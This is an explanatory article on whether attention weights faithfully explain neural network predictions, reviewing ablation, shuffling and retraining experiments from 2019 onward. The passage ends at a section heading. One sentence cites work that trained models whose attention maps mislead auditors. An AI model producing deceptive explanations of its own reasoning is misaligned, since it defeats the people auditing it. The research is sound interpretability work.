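# Can attention learn to explain its inputs? What ablation experiments show

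## What attention weights are and what explaining an input would mean

Attention is a component of neural networks that combines many inputs into one by taking a weighted average, with weights that the network computes separately for each example. The inputs are tokens, which are words, parts of words or patches of an image. A token's attention weight is its share of the average, a number between 0 and 1. The full set of weights for one example is an attention map, often drawn as a heatmap over the text or picture. Because the weights add up to 1 and each belongs to a recognisable piece of the input, an attention map looks like a list of what the model relied on, but researchers have disputed since 2019 whether it is one. Most of their evidence comes from ablations, experiments that remove or neutralise an input or a part of the model and measure how the output changes.

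Researchers have read attention weights as importance since the mechanism was introduced. Translation systems at the time encoded each source sentence as one fixed-length vector and did badly on long sentences. To fix this, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept one vector per source word and computed a new weighted average of these vectors for each word of the translation. They plotted the weights as a grid and took these plots to show which source words mattered for each translated word. In one plot, the system matches "Area" with the French "zone" and then moves back through "Economic" and "European". Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, mentioned as a side benefit that attention "could yield more interpretable models".

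### Scores, weights, average

Write q for the query, a vector that stands for whatever the layer is computing at the moment. Each token i has a key kᵢ, which the layer compares with the query, and a value vector vᵢ, the content the token contributes. The layer then computes

eᵢ = score(q, kᵢ)

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

o = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ

The middle line is the softmax function. It makes every weight positive and forces the weights to sum to 1, so a token's weight can increase only if the combined weight of the others decreases. The last line is the output. A token's weight determines what fraction of its value vector enters the sum, but doesn't affect how large that vector is.

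Two scoring functions are common. Bahdanau and colleagues used additive scoring, wᵀtanh(W₁kᵢ + W₂q), in which a small feedforward network with learned parameters w, W₁ and W₂ compares key and query. Vaswani and colleagues used the scaled dot product, q·kᵢ/√d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from spreading so far apart that the softmax puts nearly all the weight on one token, which would leave almost no gradient for training. If the entries of q and kᵢ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With d = 64, as in the original transformer, the raw scores therefore have a standard deviation of 8, and dividing by 8 reduces it to 1.

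Neither formula contains a term for explanatory importance. Training adjusts the scoring parameters, along with the rest of the network, to reduce error on the task. Weights shaped only by this training are learned attention. Attention is imposed when an experimenter fixes the weights or pushes them towards a pattern with an added loss or a design constraint.

### One layer over a recurrent encoder

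The 2019 dispute began with models much simpler than a transformer. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) and *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) used a single attention layer on top of a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and keeps a running state. The BiLSTM turns the words x₁, …, x_T into hidden states h₁, …, h_T. The attention layer takes their weighted average, Σαₜhₜ, so the hidden states act as value vectors, and a final layer converts this average into a prediction. Each text has one attention map, and only the averaging and the final layer come between it and the output.

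The hidden state hₜ sits at the position of word t, but it also carries information from the words before and after. A heatmap that colours word t according to αₜ therefore assumes that the weight on the t-th position faithfully measures the importance of the t-th input word, an assumption that *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) states explicitly. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) deliberately tested only the weaker claim that the weights rank the hidden states, the attention layer's own inputs, by importance. They did not examine how those states relate to the words, so a model could pass their test and still give misleading heatmaps.

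### Many heads, many layers

Each layer of a transformer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel. A head computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V each have one row per token. Each token's query is compared with every token's key, so a text of 100 tokens yields 10,000 weights per head. The original transformer had eight heads in each of six encoder layers. BERT-base, a language model that many attention studies examine, has twelve heads in each of twelve layers, so it produces 144 maps of weights for a single text. Someone who wants one importance score per token has to pick a map or combine them.

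The layer then joins the outputs of its heads, multiplies them by another matrix, adds back the vector each token had before the layer, normalises the result and passes it through a feedforward network. The attention map shows none of these steps. Vision transformers work the same way on image patches. In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) accept that attention weights do not directly determine a model's output, but hold that they still carry information an explanation can use.

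Within a single head, a token's contribution depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrote the head's output as a sum of terms αᵢf(xᵢ), where αᵢ is the attention weight and f(xᵢ) is the value vector multiplied by the layer's output matrix. They measured the length of each term in BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia passages. The length of f(x) typically varied by about 22% around its mean. For ordinary tokens, it had almost no relation to the attention weight (rank correlation −0.06). For the separator token, which BERT places at the end of each passage, the correlation was −0.69, so large weights went with short vectors and the two largely cancelled. Earlier work had found that separators draw unusually large weights in BERT and that altering those weights hardly affects its predictions. The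 cancellation accounts for both findings. Kobayashi and colleagues also found that BERT gives frequent words shorter vectors, which reduces their contribution, with no matching trend in the weights.

A small weight can also contribute more than a large one if it multiplies a much longer vector. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives an example in which a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1.

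### Faithful and plausible explanations

Whether this disqualifies attention as an explanation depends on what the explanation is for. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that authors often conflate. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. A heatmap is faithful to the extent that it highlights the inputs the output depends on. They worry that a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending alongside a convincing explanation will assume the explanation gives the model's actual reasons.

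Asking people whether a heatmap looks right therefore cannot establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who already knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with the explanations does not establish it either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking heatmaps and would make better decisions, even though every heatmap misstates what the model used.

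Trained models can also have one of the two properties without the other. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019), a model whose attention had received extra supervision produced more convincing maps on MPQA, a sentiment dataset. Evaluators preferred its map in 34.7% of comparisons, preferred the map of a model without the extra supervision in 18.0%, and called the rest a draw. Yet going down the supervised model's attention ranking took about 17 words to reach the most influential one, more than going through the words in random order.

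Faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so the two will always differ on some input, and Jacovi and Goldberg consider it unproductive to search for single counterexamples. They would rather know for which tasks, models and inputs a method is faithful enough to use. But nobody can observe the model's reasoning directly to check an explanation against it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results for the same explanation.

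### Importance measures and ablations

Jain and Wallace compared attention with two measures of a token's importance. Leave-one-out importance is the change in the output when the token is deleted and the model is run again. They measured this change as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of predicted probabilities. Gradient importance is the rate at which the output changes with a very small change to the token's input, and they computed it with the attention weights held fixed. For each text, they then calculated Kendall's τ between the attention weights and each measure. Kendall's τ is a rank correlation that equals 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

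They did not present either measure as the truth about the model, and neither measure is. Leave-one-out in particular misses redundant evidence. Serrano and Smith give the example of a question about sport in which any one of several sentences is enough to reveal the topic. Deleting just one of them changes the output little, so they all look unimportant. Tests that remove groups of tokens detect more of this redundant evidence. Comprehensiveness measures how much removing all the top-ranked tokens changes the output, and sufficiency measures how well those tokens support the output on their own.

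Deleting a token also affects more than the attention layer. In a BiLSTM, it changes the hidden states of the remaining words. In a transformer, it changes their queries and keys from the second layer on, and therefore the attention weights being studied. Researchers who want to isolate the attention layer instead intervene inside the model, in one of several ways.

Researchers can set one attention weight to zero and leave the others unchanged, but the weights then sum to less than 1, which a softmax never produces. Serrano and Smith avoided this by renormalising the remaining weights, that is, dividing them by their new sum. They reasoned that the averaged vector would otherwise shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred in training, so the model's output might reveal little about its normal behaviour. Transformer decoders already use this kind of renormalised ablation to stop a position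 from drawing on later ones. They set the later positions' scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives those positions zero weight and leaves the other weights summing to 1.

Researchers can also replace the whole attention map, either by giving every token the same weight (uniform attention) or by shuffling the weights among the tokens. This tests whether the distribution of attention mattered for the prediction, but does not score individual tokens. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the dispute by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), describes a measure of faithfulness that combines three stress tests: zeroing the largest weight, uniform attention and random shuffling.

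*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced value zeroing, which sets one token's value vector to zero in every head of a layer and leaves the queries, keys and weights unchanged. Within a head, this has the same effect as zeroing the token's weight without renormalising, since the product αᵢvᵢ is zero either way. The advantage of value zeroing is that it compares each token's vector before and after the change at the end of the layer, so the comparison includes the effects of the feedforward network and the other steps that an attention map omits.

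Value zeroing's inventors tested it on sentences in which one cue word determines the correct verb form, such as "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", where the plural "pictures" requires "do". BERT chose the correct form 96% of the time. Value zeroing identified the cue words better than the alternatives, whereas raw attention weights did worse than random scores. The comparison relies on a human idea of which word should matter, which Jacovi and Goldberg warn against, but this objection is weaker here because only one word can give the answer and BERT nearly always gets it right.

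Finally, one can ablate an entire head. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over many examples, which removes information specific to the current input while keeping later layers closer to the values they normally receive. Both methods test the head's role in the model, and a head can matter a great deal even if its attention map isn't a good guide to the inputs.

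All of these interventions can put a trained model into states it never reached in training. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) describes this out-of-distribution problem as the main criticism of changing attention weights directly, and presents retraining the model with different attention as the alternative. The strength of the evidence also depends on controls, such as ablating comparable tokens that should not matter.

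### A worked example

The choice between two reasonable ablations can decide whether attention looks faithful. Take three tokens with attention weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and let their values be single numbers: 0.1, 2.0 and −0.5. The output is

0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 2.0 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.07 + 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.42

Zeroing the first weight without renormalising removes 0.07 from the output and leaves 0.35. With renormalisation, the other two weights become 0.2/0.3 and 0.1/0.3, and the output rises to 0.35/0.3, or about 1.17. The same steps for the other tokens give the following results.

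| Token | Weight | Value | Output, weight zeroed | Change | Output, zeroed and renormalised | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 1.17 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.10 |

Attention ranks the tokens 1, 2, 3. Zeroing without renormalising swaps the first two, giving 2, 1, 3 and a Kendall's τ of only 0.33 with the attention ranking. Zeroing with renormalising gives the same ranking as attention.

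The arithmetic behind the reversal is short. Without renormalising, the size of the change is αᵢ|vᵢ|, the token's own term in the sum. With renormalising it is

αᵢ/(1 − αᵢ) × |vᵢ − o|

so what counts is how far the token's value lies from the output. Token 1 adds almost nothing to the sum, but it holds 70% of the average close to 0.1, and once it is gone the large value of token 2 takes over. Both figures are correct. One gives what the token put in, the other what the layer would have produced had it spread the same total attention over the rest. Leave-one-out gives the second figure in this example, provided that deleting a token leaves the scores and values of the others unchanged, which is exactly what a BiLSTM does not guarantee.

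Renormalising does not always favour attention. If the value of token 1 were about 1.17, the weighted average of the other two tokens' values, the output would be 1.17 with or without token 1. The renormalised ablation would then give token 1 an effect of zero and rank it last, even though it has 70% of the attention. The plain ablation would give it an effect of 0.82 and rank it first. This reverses the previous result for both ablations, although the attention weights are the same. Any claim about whether attention is faithful therefore needs to specify which ablation was used.

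### Three questions in one

One way attention might learn to explain its inputs is through training on the task alone. The weights of an ordinary trained model would then already track the effects of ablations. The task loss doesn't directly require this, because it depends only on the output. In the example, weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 with values of 0.7, 2.0 and about −0.07 would also give 0.42, but with the attention ranking reversed. A real network has to use the same parameters for thousands of texts, which rules out many such rearrangements, and a useful correspondence between weights and ablation effects may emerge as a by-product. The only way to find out how close it is is to measure it. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that the measurement has to respect how the model works, because a trained component computes the weights and overwriting them cuts the link between that component and the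 prediction.

If training on the task is not enough, a designer might impose the attention pattern, either by training attention towards words that people mark as relevant or by fixing the weights in advance and training the rest of the model around them. This would succeed only if ablation effects followed the imposed weights, and they might not, because the value vectors and other layers can still adjust. The supervised model on MPQA illustrates this risk, as does *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), which manipulated attention through the training procedure and produced models whose attention weights could mislead an auditor.

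One can also leave the attention weights unchanged and train a separate model, called a learned explainer, to convert them into importance scores. Weights that are poor explanations on their own could still contain enough information to predict what an ablation would do. For example, an explainer could learn that BERT's large weights on separators come with short value vectors, and discount those weights. For ordinary tokens, a weight reveals almost nothing about the length of its own value vector, so the explainer would need information from elsewhere, perhaps from the other attention maps. Eggen and colleagues instead combine weights with a fixed formula. They multiply each weight by the gradient of the model's output with respect to that weight, average the positive results over heads and layers, and divide the total among the tokens with Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing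 out a joint payoff. Because the gradients add information about the rest of the model, good scores from this method would not show that the weights alone are enough.

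## Changing the attention weights of a trained model

The most direct way to test whether ordinary training makes attention weights explanatory is to study a trained model without changing its parameters. An experimenter can compare the model's attention weights with the effect of deleting each token, or overwrite the attention weights and see whether the prediction changes. Jain and Wallace did both in 2019. Serrano and Smith, working independently that year, removed attention weights one by one until the predicted label changed. Both studies mainly used recurrent models, so their results don't necessarily apply to transformers.

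Jain and Wallace reasoned that if an attention map is faithful, its weights should agree with other measures of a token's importance, and replacing it with a different map should change the prediction.

### Agreement with deletion and gradients

They trained BiLSTMs with one attention layer on seven text classification tasks, two question-answering datasets and SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The average text length ranged from 8 tokens in the simplest question-answering task to about 2,000 in hospital discharge summaries. For comparison, they also trained an averaging model, in which each token's vector depends on that token alone.

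The table gives the mean Kendall's τ between the attention weights and the two importance measures, leave-one-out and gradients, for seven of the tasks. A range means the value differed between predicted classes.

| Task | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentiment of single sentences) | 0.33–0.34 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 |
| IMDB (sentiment of film reviews) | 0.30–0.31 | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
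| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.05–0.14 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes (from discharge summaries) | 0.38–0.44 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 |
| CNN (questions on news articles) | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| bAbI task 2 (questions on toy stories) | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| SNLI (inference) | 0.43–0.44 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.34 means that two rankings put 67% of token pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. On 20 Newsgroups, the attention and leave-one-out rankings put only 53 to 57% of pairs in the same order. That dataset may be an unfair test, since Wiegreffe and Pinter later found that uniform attention did almost as well there and excluded it. But the BiLSTM's correlations are modest on every task in the table.

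Significance tests add little here, because a weak correlation is much easier to detect in a long text than in a short one. The leave-one-out correlation was significant for 47% of the SST sentences that the model classified as negative and for every Diabetes summary, but the average SST sentence has 19 tokens and the average summary has 1,858.

Jain and Wallace admit that how strong the correlation should be is subjective, and that τ may understate the agreement because it counts the order of tokens that hardly matter. They answer that this noise should equally lower the correlation between leave-one-out and gradients. But those two measures agreed with each other better than attention agreed with leave-one-out, by more than 0.2 on average, and SNLI was the only exception. They couldn't rule out that attention and the other measures agree about the few most important tokens and disagree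 about the rest.

Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the work convincing, but not everyone did. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) recounts an objection by Neely and colleagues, who consider agreement between methods the wrong test because it assumes that one of the methods is nearly ideal. They also found little correlation among a range of importance measures. The objection has some force here because leave-one-out and gradients both change one token at a time, so they can agree with each other and still miss the same redundant evidence. The low correlations therefore show that attention ranks tokens differently from two reasonable measures, but not which ranking is closest to what the model does.

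### Why the averaging model agreed better

In the averaging model, the gradient correlation on SST rises from about 0.40 to 0.69. Jain and Wallace attribute the gap to the recurrent encoder, which can mix information from every word into each hidden state. The averaging model passes each word's embedding through one small layer before the attention step, so each vector contains no information from neighbouring words.

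The formula for the gradient makes the difference visible. With the attention weights held fixed, and θ for the parameters of the final layer, the gradient for word t in a BiLSTM is proportional to

Σₛ αₛ θ·(∂hₛ/∂xₜ)

The sum runs over all positions s, because changing word t changes the hidden states around it. A word with a tiny weight of its own can have a large gradient if it affects a neighbour that has a large weight. In the averaging model, word t affects only its own state, and the sum shrinks to one term:

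αₜ θ·(∂hₜ/∂xₜ)

The attention weight is now a factor of the importance score it is supposed to predict. Some of the improvement therefore comes from the measure itself, and a correlation of 0.69 is less impressive than it looks. However, the averaging model's correlations were also higher, by about 0.375 on average, in the leave-one-out results, which don't depend on holding attention fixed.

A simpler encoder can also reduce accuracy. The averaging models classified about as well as the BiLSTMs but were much worse at question answering, so the 0.84 on bAbI task 2 comes from a model that did the task poorly. For sentiment or topic classification, someone who wants weights that track the words could use the simpler model and lose little accuracy.

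### Shuffled weights and rival maps

The low correlations mean that attention ranks tokens differently from gradients, but the prediction might still depend on the particular attention weights the model computed. To test this, Jain and Wallace kept each text's hidden states fixed, randomly shuffled its attention weights 100 times, and took the median change in the output.

For many texts, shuffling the attention weights changed the model's output only slightly, even though one token had held a large share of the attention. One example is a film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time". The model gives it a score of 0.01, where 0 is negative, and puts much of its attention on "waste". Shuffling the weights changed the score by a median of 0.006.

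They then used an optimiser to search for rival maps. For each text, it searched for several sets of weights as far as possible from the original and from one another. It penalised any set that changed the output by more than 0.01 for text classification or 0.05 for question answering, where there are more possible answers and small changes add up. They measured the distance between maps with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 (ln 2) when two distributions have no token in common. For a substantial number of texts, the search found maps near that maximum distance from the original. The film review kept its score of 0.01 when nearly all the attention went to the word "was".

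It helps to see why such maps are so easy to find. In a binary classifier the output is

ŷ = σ(Σₜ αₜsₜ), where sₜ = θ·hₜ

Here σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and sₜ is the score the text would receive if position t had all the attention. The prediction depends on the attention weights αₜ only through the sum Σₜ αₜsₜ. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so its weights can vary in 178 independent directions, and keeping the sum fixed removes only one of them. If the encoder has also spread information about the verdict across the whole review, the scores sₜ are all similar and almost any weighting gives the same result.

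The tolerance of 0.01 also allows large changes in the weighted sum when the model is confident. A score of 0.01 corresponds to a sum of about −4.6, and a rival map stays within the tolerance as long as its sum is below about −3.9, however low it goes. For a review scored at 0.5, the sum could change by only about 0.04 either way.

Jain and Wallace expected that when one token received most of the attention, it would be harder to find very different attention weights that gave nearly the same prediction. They found only a weak tendency of this kind.

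The Diabetes task was the main exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output substantially, and the only rival maps the search found were close to the original. Summaries that the model classed as negative behaved like texts in the other tasks. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few tokens in a summary are nearly decisive evidence of diabetes. In the formula, those tokens would have high scores sₜ and the rest would not, so moving attention away from them would lower the sum and, with it, the prediction.

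The correlations would not have shown this. For Diabetes, attention correlated slightly less with gradients on the positive predictions (0.38) than on the negative ones (0.47), although the map mattered far more for the positive ones. A ranking of 1,858 tokens can correlate only moderately with gradients overall and still have the few decisive tokens at the top.

### Removing weights until the label changes

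Shuffling tests all of a map's weights at once, so it cannot show which ones mattered. Serrano and Smith instead removed weights in a chosen order and renormalised the rest after each removal. Their models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Some were hierarchical, applying attention to the words of each sentence and then to the sentences, and the tests altered only the sentence weights. Others had a single layer of attention over all the words.

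They first removed only the largest weight and compared the result with removing another weight chosen at random. Removing the largest weight nearly always changed the output probabilities more. When it didn't, the two weights were usually close in size. This is the best evidence for attention in the 2019 experiments, but the differences in effect were often tiny. Even when the largest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4, removing it often had hardly more effect than removing the random one.

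The label also rarely changed. The figures below show the share of test texts whose label changed. They are sums of figures that Serrano and Smith report for the hierarchical recurrent models.

| Dataset | Largest weight removed | Random weight removed | Neither removal changed the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 9.2% | 1.8% | 89.6% |
| IMDB | 14.4% | 3.6% | 84.2% |
| Amazon | 10.3% | 5.4% | 87.1% |
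| Yelp | 10.4% | 3.4% | 87.7% |

The largest weight was thus two to five times as likely as a random one to determine the label, but it did so only about one time in ten. This surprised Serrano and Smith, because the hierarchical models usually divide their attention among ten sentences or fewer. Redundant evidence probably explains part of the result.

To deal with redundancy, they kept removing weights in ranked order, starting from the top, until the label changed. A good ranking should change the label after few removals. They compared four rankings: by attention weight, at random, by the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to each weight, and by that gradient multiplied by the weight. Comparing each ranking with the smallest set of weights whose removal changes the label would have been better, but the number of sets to check grows exponentially with the length of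 the text.

Ranking by attention usually beat a random order but often did clearly worse than ranking by gradients. In each of the 16 models that had an encoder, the gradient ranking found a smaller set than attention in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse. In ten of these models, it found a smaller set for more than half of all test texts. Multiplying the gradient by the weight often improved the ranking slightly more. The gradient's advantage is consistent with how the attention layer is computed, since the gradient with respect to a weight depends on the hidden state that the weight multiplies and so contains information about content that the weight alone lacks.

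This comparison also avoids the objection that Neely and colleagues raised against correlations, because Serrano and Smith judged the rankings by the model's own label instead of treating gradients as the truth. A smaller set that changes the label is a counterexample to the attention ranking, whether or not gradients are reliable.

In 14 of Serrano and Smith's 24 models, however, removing only the item that gradients ranked highest changed the label less often than removing only the item that attention ranked highest. Gradients were better at identifying groups of influential items, but attention was often better at identifying the single most influential one, which is how many people use a heatmap. Removing that one item seldom changed the label, though.

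Under every ranking, a surprisingly large number of items had to be removed before the label changed. In several models, the typical text kept its label until all or nearly all of the items were gone. This was especially striking in the single-layer recurrent models, because they attend over hundreds of words and give most of them tiny weights. Removing the few words that stand out in the heatmap did not change the label, which changed only after many words with small weights were removed too. Serrano and Smith excluded texts whose label never changed, even when the attention layer's output was replaced with zeros, so the reported figures probably understate how resistant the predictions were to removals.

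They suspected the recurrent encoder, as Jain and Wallace had, and tested this by limiting how far it could spread information. In one set of models, a convolutional encoder let each word's vector draw on at most two neighbours on either side, and labels changed after far fewer removals. In another set with no encoder, a much smaller share of the weights had to be removed to change the label, and ranking weights by attention worked about as well as ranking them by gradient, or better. Ranking by the product of gradient and weight still often required fewer removals. Random removal also worked better than before, which suggests that these models' decisions were simply more fragile.

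The two studies' agreement on this point is more informative than either headline result. When no earlier layer mixes information between words, the attention weights give a usable if imperfect ranking of the words' importance. When a recurrent encoder copies the evidence into many positions, the model can do without any one of them, so the weights are a poor guide to which words the prediction depends on. Serrano and Smith limit their conclusion to classification, the final attention layer and influence on the winning label. They did not test multi-head attention or the scaled dot product. Jain and Wallace tried the dot product in their single-layer models and got results comparable to those for additive scoring.

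### Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace later in 2019. They did not dispute the correlations, but argued that the shuffled and rival maps do not support the conclusion that attention is not explanation.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first object that an experimenter can't swap attention weights independently of the rest of the network, because the component that computes them is trained together with it. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from this component and chose new ones for each text separately. They never showed that a single set of parameters would produce all of these weights, so they did not find an alternative model. A valid alternative would have to be a trained model that gives similar predictions with different attention weights across a whole dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained such models and found that the attention weights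 could not move as far from the originals as the text-by-text search had suggested.

Jain and Wallace concede much of this in the revised version of their paper, which they put online after Wiegreffe and Pinter had published their argument in a blog post. They write that the rival weights might be unlikely under the attention layer. This leaves a narrower claim about sensitivity, which is that, given the hidden states, the final prediction of these BiLSTMs often depends very little on how the attention layer weights them. Shuffling the weights is enough to establish that, even if the model would never produce the shuffled weights.

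Overwriting the attention weights may give the final layer inputs unlike those it saw in training, which could make its output meaningless. This is a more serious concern when an intervention changes the prediction, because the unusual input may have caused the change. Here the prediction mostly stayed the same. A shuffled attention map also still produces a weighted average of the same hidden states, so the result is one the attention layer could have formed for that text. The same is true of Serrano and Smith's removals, although late in a removal sequence the remaining weights look nothing like a normal map.

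Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that a second explanation does not refute the first. People use attention as an explanation of a prediction, but Jain and Wallace require it to be the only one. A binary classifier reduces 179 tokens to one number, so many sets of attention weights will give the same result, but the trained model still computes one particular set.

In one of Jain and Wallace's toy stories, John and Sandra both travel to the garden, and the question is where Sandra is. The original attention map focuses on the word "garden" in the sentence about Sandra. The alternative map focuses on the same word in the sentence about John, and the output changes by 0.003. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that a hidden state tends to reflect the word at its position, so either occurrence supports the answer "garden". A reader would still draw different conclusions from the two maps about whether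 the model had connected Sandra with the garden.

The film review is a harder case for them. The word "was" is not another good reason to call a review negative. Most likely, the hidden state at "was" contains negative sentiment from the surrounding words, possibly including "waste". If so, "waste" may well have mattered, as the original heatmap indicates, and the rival map is misleading only because it uses a single word to label a state that combines information from several. Every BiLSTM heatmap, including the original, has this defect.

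Jain and Wallace accept that a prediction can have several plausible explanations. They would want a model to highlight all of them, but grant that someone else might be satisfied with a map that shows sufficient evidence and leaves out the rest. Wiegreffe and Pinter think it makes sense to demand a unique map when the goal is a faithful account of how inputs lead to outputs, but not when the goal is only a plausible rationale. They also see value in testing counterfactual maps. The two pairs differ less than their papers' titles suggest. Both deny that a heatmap from these models is the one true account of a prediction. They disagree about whether interventions on single texts can show that it is no account at all, and Wiegreffe and Pinter have the better argument on that point.

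Grimsley and colleagues (2020) drew on philosophical accounts of explanation to argue that attention layers over text cannot provide causal explanations, and recommended non-causal kinds instead. The experiments don't support a claim this broad, since changing the weights did change the positive Diabetes predictions. Chaszczewicz reports that Vashishth and colleagues defended attention, arguing that the 2019 papers had all tested one type of language task and that attention explains more in others. This criticism fits Serrano and Smith, who tested only classification, better than Jain and Wallace, whose BiLSTMs also had weak correlations on question answering and inference.

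### Redistributing attention in transformers

A transformer has many more places to intervene, and a change in one layer's attention can disappear before it reaches the output. *Concept-Grounded Attention* (2026), which describes a method for adding graph structure to a model's attention, treats a changed attention map as necessary but insufficient evidence that the generated text will change. Its evaluation therefore compares outputs each time it measures attention.

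Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, applied this kind of test to four small language models: GPT-2, two sizes of LLaMA-3.2, and OPT-1.3B. They observed that attention falls steeply with distance. In GPT-2, averaged over all heads and layers, a token 50 positions back gets about 90% less weight than one five positions back. They hypothesized that function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation marks) relay information across this gap. If these tokens are useful because of the attention they receive, giving them more should help the model use distant context.

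The researchers added a constant δ to the attention score of every function token before the softmax, in all heads and layers, and tried values of δ up to 2. At δ = 2, the average attention weight at function-token positions rose by 16 to 24% relative to its original value. It went from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in the smaller LLaMA.

The predicted improvement mostly did not appear. GPT-2 and the smaller LLaMA showed no significant gain at any distance after correction for multiple tests. OPT improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances but got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, so the net effect was near zero. The larger LLaMA got worse by as much as 5 points, but Dangal and Shakya ran it with only two random seeds and call the result preliminary. The largest harm they cite also came from the smallest bias, δ = 0.1, which is odd if the extra attention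 caused the harm.

They conclude that average attention describes what a model does without controlling it. The experiment gives this some support, but several weaknesses limit it:

- They confirmed that attention had shifted only at a distance of five tokens. At 40 to 90 tokens, where the missing benefit matters most, the bias may not have taken hold.
- The shift was small for such a strong push. Adding 2 to a score multiplies the token's weight by about 7.4 relative to tokens without the bias. Function tokens may already have held most of the attention, or the reported average may include other tokens, since OPT's starting value of 0.0113 equals its average attention to any token five positions back.
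- They report the effects as changes in "degradation", a word they use elsewhere both for the decline of attention with distance and for damage to predictions. They don't spell out which they measured here, and only the second would be a test of behaviour.

In a companion experiment consistent with their conclusion, inserting commas at likely clause boundaries harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than inserting random content words. At a distance of 80 tokens, the probability of the target word fell by 0.007 with commas and by 0.029 with random words. Dangal and Shakya infer that function tokens help through the information in their hidden states, and that a new comma adds to this information while a bias towards existing tokens does not. But they applied the bias in every layer, so it altered hidden states too. They also inserted the random words at random positions, so some of the commas'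 advantage may come from their placement.

Dangal and Shakya also asked whether models whose attention declines faster are worse at retrieving facts. Each trial contained four similar facts about invented names, and the model had to rank the right name above the other three. Random ranking would succeed 25% of the time. At a distance of 10 tokens, the smaller LLaMA and OPT both scored about 36%. At 80 tokens, OPT scored 84.0% and LLaMA 58.5%. By the paper's own figures, attention had by then fallen by 82% in OPT and 90% in LLaMA, so the model that kept more attention was also more accurate. Dangal and Shakya nevertheless present this result as the opposite of what attention would predict. Better evidence for their view is that both models became more accurate with distance while their attention to distant tokens fell. This is also uncertain, because the spacing between the facts changed along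 with the distance.

*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five text interventions without altering any weights. Only one affected the behaviour under study, and it drew less attention than two that had no effect. Interventions with more surprising wording drew more attention. This shows that more attention need not mean more influence, but five conditions are too few to measure how closely the two are usually related.

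These averages cannot show whether particular heads matter. Dangal and Shakya biased all heads equally, and they acknowledge that the mean could hide a few heads that do route useful information. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) redistributes attention only in selected heads and records how often the model switches to a chosen answer. Each of the four possible answers serves as the target in turn, so the score is exactly 25% if the intervention has the same effect whatever the target. A control changes the values that pass through the head but not its attention weights, which separates the effect of where a head attends from the effect of what it passes on.

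## Retraining models with attention fixed in advance

When an experimenter overwrites the attention weights of a trained model, the rest of the network cannot adjust. The experimenter can instead fix the attention weights first and then train the rest of the network. If the resulting model does as well as one that learned its own attention weights, the task did not require learned attention. As Wiegreffe and Pinter put it, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", so a heatmap of learned weights is unlikely to explain how a model performs that task.

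The final layer is trained with the fixed weights, so its inputs at test time resemble those in training, which removes the main objection to overwriting. But the retrained network is a different model with its own hidden states, so its success shows what the task requires and gives only indirect evidence of what the original model relied on.

### Uniform attention as a baseline

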